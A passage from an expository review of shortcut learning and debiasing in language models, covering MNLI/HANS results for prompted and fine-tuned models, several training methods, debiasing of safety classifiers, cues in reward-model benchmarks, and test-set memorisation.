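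RoBERTa's lower worst-group accuracy may reflect missed toxic comments rather than reliance on identity words. BERT's worst group is toxic comments that mention Christians, where a shortcut from identity words to "toxic" would raise accuracy. If RoBERTa's worst group is also a toxic one, its lower score means that it misses more abuse, and is only weak evidence about how it uses identity words. Last-layer retraining on balanced groups, with many more toxic comments in the data, nearly closed the gap, bringing RoBERTa to 72.1% and BERT to 71.8%. Under either interpretation, the better pretrained model still needed debiasing on this task.

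### Prompting without fine-tuning

A prompted language model receives the task as an instruction and answers without training on the dataset. In Alavi's table, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the lowest MNLI accuracy and the highest HANS accuracy, which looks like an extreme form of the trade-off. By the break-even rule, choosing it over standard DeBERTa would raise overall accuracy only if more than 77% of inputs resembled HANS.

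The gap between MNLI and HANS accuracy reflects labelling habits as well as robustness. Fine-tuning teaches a model how MNLI's workers distinguished the labels. Suppose the premise is "She left her umbrella at the office" and the hypothesis is "She owns an umbrella." A worker may well have written this hypothesis as an entailment, but a strict reader would call it neutral because the umbrella could be borrowed. A prompted model that answers "neutral" is then marked wrong on MNLI even though it hasn't misread either sentence. Confusing neutral with contradiction also counts as an error on MNLI but not on HANS, which merges the two labels.

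The prompted model's accuracy on the two halves of HANS suggests that it is strict in this way. It was right on 88.9% of the non-entailments but only about 75.5% of the entailments, compared with 99.8% of the entailments for standard DeBERTa. The prompted model's higher overall accuracy could therefore come from requiring stronger evidence to answer "entailment" rather than from understanding the sentences better.

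A rough calculation separates the two. Suppose each model gives every pair a score for entailment, and the scores for the two labels follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is then

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{ent}}) + \Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{non}})$$

where $a_{\text{ent}}$ and $a_{\text{non}}$ are the accuracies on the two halves. It is about 1.9 for the prompted model and 3.0 for DeBERTa. With the threshold midway between the curves, accuracy on HANS would be $\Phi(d/2)$, or about 83% and 93%. On this estimate DeBERTa distinguishes the labels better and merely has a badly placed threshold for HANS. The assumption is crude, since accuracy differs so much between the HANS cells. Varying the threshold on the actual scores would test it directly.

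The HANS results also make the prompted model look better than it does on the Shortcut Suite, where its lowest score across the six shortcut sets was 49.4%, compared with 63.6% for standard DeBERTa and 53.1% for the small Qwen model. All the prompted results come from a single run.

The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the model. On the bird pictures, Alavi also tested CLIP, which classifies an image by matching it to written descriptions. Without fine-tuning, one version of CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 73.6% with prompts that mentioned species, 46.3% with plain class names and 32.8% with prompts that mentioned habitat. Fine-tuning on the biased pictures raised worst-group accuracy to 81.4%. A prompted model has not learnt the shortcuts of a particular training set, but it can have others from pretraining, and a poorly worded prompt can strengthen them.

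### Telling a language model which shortcut to avoid

Prompting and fine-tuning can be combined. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, describe the right and the wrong way to solve a task in plain language and use both descriptions during training. Each training example appears three times: alone, after the correct instruction and after the misleading one. The loss is

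$$L = L_0 + \lambda\,(L_+ - \gamma L_-)$$

where $L_0$, $L_+$ and $L_-$ are the cross-entropy losses on the correct answer in the three versions. The minus sign trains the model to find the correct answer less likely after the misleading instruction. At test time the model sees no instruction of either kind.

Their simplest experiment shows why this can help. Every training example gives two numbers and an answer, such as 13, 17 and 15, so "add two to the first" and "subtract two from the second" fit equally well. The phrase "nobody is" in SNLI creates the same ambiguity. Standard training of LLaMA 3.1 8B followed the "add two" rule on 65.3% of test examples where the rules disagree. The method raised this to 96.3% when given a sentence saying that only the first number matters.

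For natural language inference, Gao and colleagues trained on 1,000 MNLI pairs with two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so the MNLI scores below are not comparable with the three-label scores elsewhere.

| Model | Training | MNLI matched | HANS | HANS entailment | HANS non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Standard | 92.0% | 69.6% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| | Correct instruction only | 91.7% | 70.6% | 98.9% | 42.3% |
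| | Both instructions | 91.5% | 73.1% | 98.7% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Standard | 92.8% | 72.2% | 99.2% | 45.1% |
| | Correct instruction only | 92.8% | 71.5% | 99.5% | 43.4% |
| | Both instructions | 92.9% | 74.7% | 99.0% | 50.3% |

The full method added 2.5 to 3.5 points on HANS. LLaMA lost 0.5 points on MNLI, or six of the 1,200 test pairs. Gao and colleagues didn't use HANS to choose settings, but the instructions name HANS's three kinds of overlap, so the result applies to a developer who already knows the shortcut.

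After standard fine-tuning on only 1,000 pairs, Qwen 2.5 7B was right on 99.2% of HANS entailments and 45.1% of non-entailments. Alavi's prompted Qwen model of the same size scored 75.5% and 88.9%. The two studies used different prompts and label sets, but the comparison suggests that a little fine-tuning is enough to make a model much more likely to treat word overlap as entailment. The calculation above gives a distance of 2.3 for the fine-tuned model, so its threshold for predicting entailment may have moved without any loss in its ability to tell the labels apart.

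Gao and colleagues also report large gains in toxicity detection. On comments that mention gender groups, LLaMA's accuracy rose from 88.3% to 92.6% and its macro F1 from 0.76 to 0.86. Weakening an identity shortcut probably doesn't explain most of this gain, because LLaMA reached a macro F1 of 0.85 with a ten-word instruction that described insults and attacks as toxic and didn't mention identity. The main instruction also includes a request to catch as many toxic comments as possible, which by itself would help a classifier that was missing many of them.

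In a third task, the model chose among five diagnoses for a written medical case. Half of the training cases contained an early suggestion, which was right 70% of the time. The method raised accuracy from 65.8% to 68.2% on cases without a suggestion and from 37.0% to 45.2% on cases with a misleading one. Neither test set has the training data's mix of cases, in which following the suggestion often gives the right answer, so the effect on in-distribution accuracy is unknown.

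### When the challenge set is in the training data

Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *C2PO*, report much higher HANS scores by training language models on pairs of explanations. For each input, GPT-4o writes one chain of reasoning that reaches the correct answer and another that relies on a named shortcut and reaches a wrong one. The model being trained gives each explanation $r$ a score $S(r)$, which is its average log-probability per token multiplied by 0.1. With $\Delta = S(r^+) - S(r^-)$ for the sound and the biased explanation, the loss is

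$$L = -0.7\,\log\sigma(\Delta) + 0.3\,\max(0,\; 1-\Delta)^2$$

The first term shrinks as the model comes to prefer the sound explanation, while the second continues to affect training until $\Delta$ reaches 1. $\Delta$ will rarely get that high, because with the factor of 0.1 it would need an average gap of 10 in log-probability, making a typical token of the biased explanation about 22,000 times less likely than one of the sound explanation.

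With this method, LLaMA-2-13B reached 86.2% on MNLI and 95.9% on HANS, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached 98.1% and 99.6%. But Feng and colleagues built their 15,388 training examples partly from MNLI and HANS. Although they kept the training and test examples separate, all HANS pairs come from a small set of templates, so the test pairs resemble the training pairs in form. HANS accuracy is therefore in-distribution accuracy here. It shows that a model can learn the HANS constructions from examples, but not whether it would avoid relying on word overlap in other sentences.

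The effect on MNLI accuracy is also unclear. A second table in the paper, which compares the DeepSeek model with GPT-4, lists the DeepSeek model's MNLI accuracy as 65.9% rather than 98.1%, with the same 99.6% on HANS. A score of 98.1% would mean no trade-off, while 65.9% would mean a severe one. The lower figure could be correct, since other preference-training methods in the comparison scored 97% to 98% on HANS and only 65% on MNLI.

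### Safety classifiers and reward models

Developers of language models use text classifiers to screen prompts and answers. Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, debiased such classifiers without retraining them. They trained a small model, with around a thousand parameters, that takes the scores of three existing classifiers as input. Its training data contained several versions of each text that differed only in the identity group. They gave more weight to the groups that an earlier version of the small model had scored worst.

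They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how well the scores rank harmful texts above harmless ones across all thresholds. For hate, this area fell by 1.8% on the original test set and rose by 13.9% on the counterfactual one. For violence, it fell by 0.1% and rose by 12.8%. The variance of the scores among versions of the same text fell by more than 60% for both categories. Since the measure doesn't depend on a threshold, these gains can't come from flagging more or fewer texts, unlike those from score scaling.

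The team produced the edits in the counterfactual test set in the same way as those in the training data, so the test set is not an independent check. The small model also never sees the text, so if all three classifiers give too much weight to the same identity word, it has little information to correct them with. Some identity swaps also change the meaning of a text. Sturman and colleagues removed a request for a "cool straight bar", which was adapted from a request for an LGBTQ+ bar, because it could read as exclusionary.

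Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, face a similar problem. Ravuru and Srivastava searched for cues in RewardBench2, a benchmark of answers marked as chosen or rejected according to people's preferences. In one part, answers of more than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of rejection. In the safety part, answers that used a refusal phrase in reply to a request for personal information had 161 times the odds of being chosen. Refusing may be the right answer, in which case penalising a reward model for using that cue would remove part of the core signal. Ravuru and Srivastava did not train or test a reward model on these data, so their search identifies available cues but does not show which ones a model uses or how much accuracy it would lose without them.

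### Public test sets and memorisation

MNLI has been public since 2017 and HANS since 2019, so the text used to pretrain a recent language model may contain both, including the labels, and high accuracy could reflect memorisation. The prompted Qwen model had probably not memorised all of either set, since it got about a quarter of the MNLI pairs and a quarter of the HANS entailments wrong. Partial memorisation is harder to rule out, and it would inflate both in-distribution accuracy on MNLI and out-of-distribution accuracy on HANS.

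*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests eight language models on items with parts removed, such as the nouns. A model that still answers correctly may remember the original item or may be using cues that survive the deletion, so corrupting the items doesn't show which explanation is right. All the systems that answered directly, whatever their size, kept much more of their performance on MNLI than on ANLI. The eight models also showed the same shortcut pattern on items they had not seen before, which memory can't explain. Only a model that reasoned before answering departed from the general pattern, so results for direct answers may not carry over to the reasoning models that now lead the field.

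New test pairs are a safer check for memorisation than corrupted old ones. A developer can write templates that use the HANS constructions with different vocabulary and sentence frames, keep them private, and compare accuracy on them with accuracy on the public set. A large drop would suggest that the model had memorised the public pairs or their templates. The same comparison is needed for ordinary text, because memorised MNLI items would raise in-distribution accuracy and distort the measured loss from debiasing.
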